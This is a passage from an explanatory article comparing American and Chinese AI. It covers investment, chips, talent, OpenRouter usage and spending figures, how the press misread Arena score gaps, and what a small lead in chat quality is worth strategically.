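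| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | Models that Epoch AI didn't select |
| Data centres, 2025 | 5,427 | 449 | Size, computing capacity and how heavily companies use them |
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% | How much each patent matters |
| AI authors and inventors, 2025 | 220,520 | – | China |

The investment figure counts private financing, such as venture capital, for companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. A single deal can change it substantially. OpenAI's $40 billion round in March 2025 was more than three times China's total for the year.

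Stanford HAI puts private investment in generative AI alone at $1.5 billion in China and $163.6 billion in the United States. The Chinese figure probably doesn't cover what Chinese companies spent on generative models, because ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent can pay for theirs with revenue from other businesses, which the data doesn't include. Google and Meta can do the same, so the American figure is also too low.

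Counting state money changes the ratio more. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government guidance funds, which invest for both profit and policy goals, put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The US government spent $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. Private investment from 2013 to 2025 came to $757.3 billion in the United States and $131.8 billion in China, a ratio of 5.7 to 1. Adding each country's state money lowers the ratio to about 2.5 to 1. The periods don't match exactly, so this is a rough figure, but it is far below the 23 to 1 that most reports quoted for 2025.

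Computing power is harder to compare. American models appear to use more of it in training, but Stanford HAI can't fully confirm this because American companies don't publish how much they use. It also estimates each designer's share of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, with Nvidia above 60% and Huawei's share small but growing. These shares don't show which countries the chips are in. Some are in China despite American export limits, and Axios mentions extensive smuggling networks. Both countries also depend on Taiwan, where TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

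An Arena score reflects the quality of a model's answers, but a country's AI capability also depends on how many answers it has the chips to produce. If two countries had equally good models but very different numbers of chips, one could run far more AI agents, experiments and services than the other.

The AI Index doesn't compare American and Chinese AI talent, because its data on AI authors and inventors exclude China. The widely quoted 89% drop since 2017 in the number of researchers moving to the United States therefore doesn't show that China gained them. Rogelberg cites better evidence on China, a 2025 study by Stanford's Hoover Institution that found nearly all the researchers behind DeepSeek's five main papers had studied or trained in China. The study's finding covers only one company, but it suggests that China can train people for frontier work at home.

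### Which models do people use and pay for?

Arena's voters don't pay for the answers or see what they cost. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, records both use and spending, and the two give opposite impressions.

Chinese models are far ahead in use. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, gives these figures for 23 to 29 November 2026:

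| | Tokens | Share of all traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Seven Chinese models in the top ten | 165.9 trillion | 65.8% |
| Three American models in the top ten | 18.3 trillion | 7.3% |
| All models outside the top ten | 67.8 trillion | 26.9% |

The nine-to-one ratio covers only the top ten models, but even if every other model were American, Chinese models would still have almost twice the American traffic. The lead is new, since none of the nine models listed in the first week of December 2025 was Chinese. The lead also depends heavily on DeepSeek, because one DeepSeek model accounted for about 40% of all traffic.

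Customers spend more on American models than on Chinese ones. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had about 12% of the tokens on OpenRouter but roughly half of the spending. If both figures are right, customers paid about seven times as much for a token from Anthropic as for the average token from its competitors. 刘 reports that in November, seven of the ten models with the highest customer spending on coding were not Chinese. That ranking covers only coding, which made up 16.2% of spending on the platform.

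Together, these figures suggest that developers give most routine work to cheap models and pay more for American ones when the task justifies it. But OpenRouter covers only a small part of the market. It excludes traffic through the companies' own services, cloud platforms, consumer apps and copies that businesses run themselves. Token counts are also a poor measure of useful work, because a wordier model uses more tokens for the same task.

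### How the press used the score

In April, Caixin Global's headline, *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), referred only to model performance, as Stanford HAI had done. Other outlets changed what the numbers meant. For example, Quartz wrote that the top American model led by "just 2.7 percentage points", although Arena scores aren't percentages.

The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) contained several errors of this kind. It reported that the gap had fallen to 2.7% from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The newer figure is a difference in Arena scores, but the older range matches the differences in the percentage of correct answers on two exams, MMLU and HumanEval, at the end of 2023. The gap in Arena scores has also shrunk a lot since May 2023, so the article could have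 made its point with those scores alone.

The Next Web also described the gap as "2.7% and shrinking", but Stanford HAI's figures show that it had grown since February 2025. The article credited China with a lead in its "talent pipeline", but the AI Index lacks the data on China to show this. It also reported that both countries' counts of notable models had risen, while Stanford HAI states that they fell. The Next Web may have compared the new counts with those in the previous edition, but the two aren't comparable because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its list.

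In July, Axios wrote that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". Its main evidence was Kimi K3's first place on Arena's front-end coding list. Axios also reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Opus 4.8 on the Text leaderboard, but didn't mention that Kimi K3 had entered in ninth place. Axios suggested that the eight-month American lead estimated by the US government might have collapsed. Arena's results couldn't show that, because the government had tested a different Chinese model on different, mostly harder tasks. Axios did point out that new American models were on the way.

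Within a week of the same release, President Donald Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, DW reported. Axios expected the news to affect the debate on safety rules too, since stricter rules could slow American laboratories while Chinese ones sped up.

People also disagree about what Chinese progress means for chip export limits. Some take it as proof that the limits have failed. Anthropic argues that they should stay, because the progress depends "in significant part" on distillation, and large-scale distillation itself needs advanced chips. According to the Hoover study, China's home-grown talent poses a challenge that export limits alone can't meet. Leaderboard scores can't resolve this disagreement, because they don't show which chips, data or people went into a model.

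### How much is a small gap in chat worth?

Near-equal chat quality is an achievement for Chinese companies, which reached it while the United States restricted their access to the best chips. It also matters strategically because many of their models are open-weight, so a foreign government or business can run them on its own computers without depending on an American supplier. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that for 98% of customers, a difference of 1 or 2% "isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more". If he is right, American companies will have trouble charging enough to recover their investments.

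OpenRouter's traffic supports Graylin's view of routine work, but the savings can be smaller than the difference in price. Axios reported that Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, while Artificial Analysis found that Kimi K3 cost more to run on long office tasks. A customer's bill depends on how many tokens the model uses as well as the price per token.

The other view, which DW describes as Washington's, is that the most advanced systems matter most, because the country that controls them could gain a lasting military, economic and scientific advantage. On this view, the important gap is the one on hard tasks, or between the two countries' unreleased models, and a few points in everyday chat matter little. The argument holds only if the United States keeps its lead long enough to do something with it that China can't soon match.

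How much an eight-month lag matters depends on the task. Someone writing a letter to a landlord loses almost nothing by using a model that is eight months behind. But if a new model can find serious software flaws that others have missed, the country that has it first gets eight months to repair its own systems or attack those of others.
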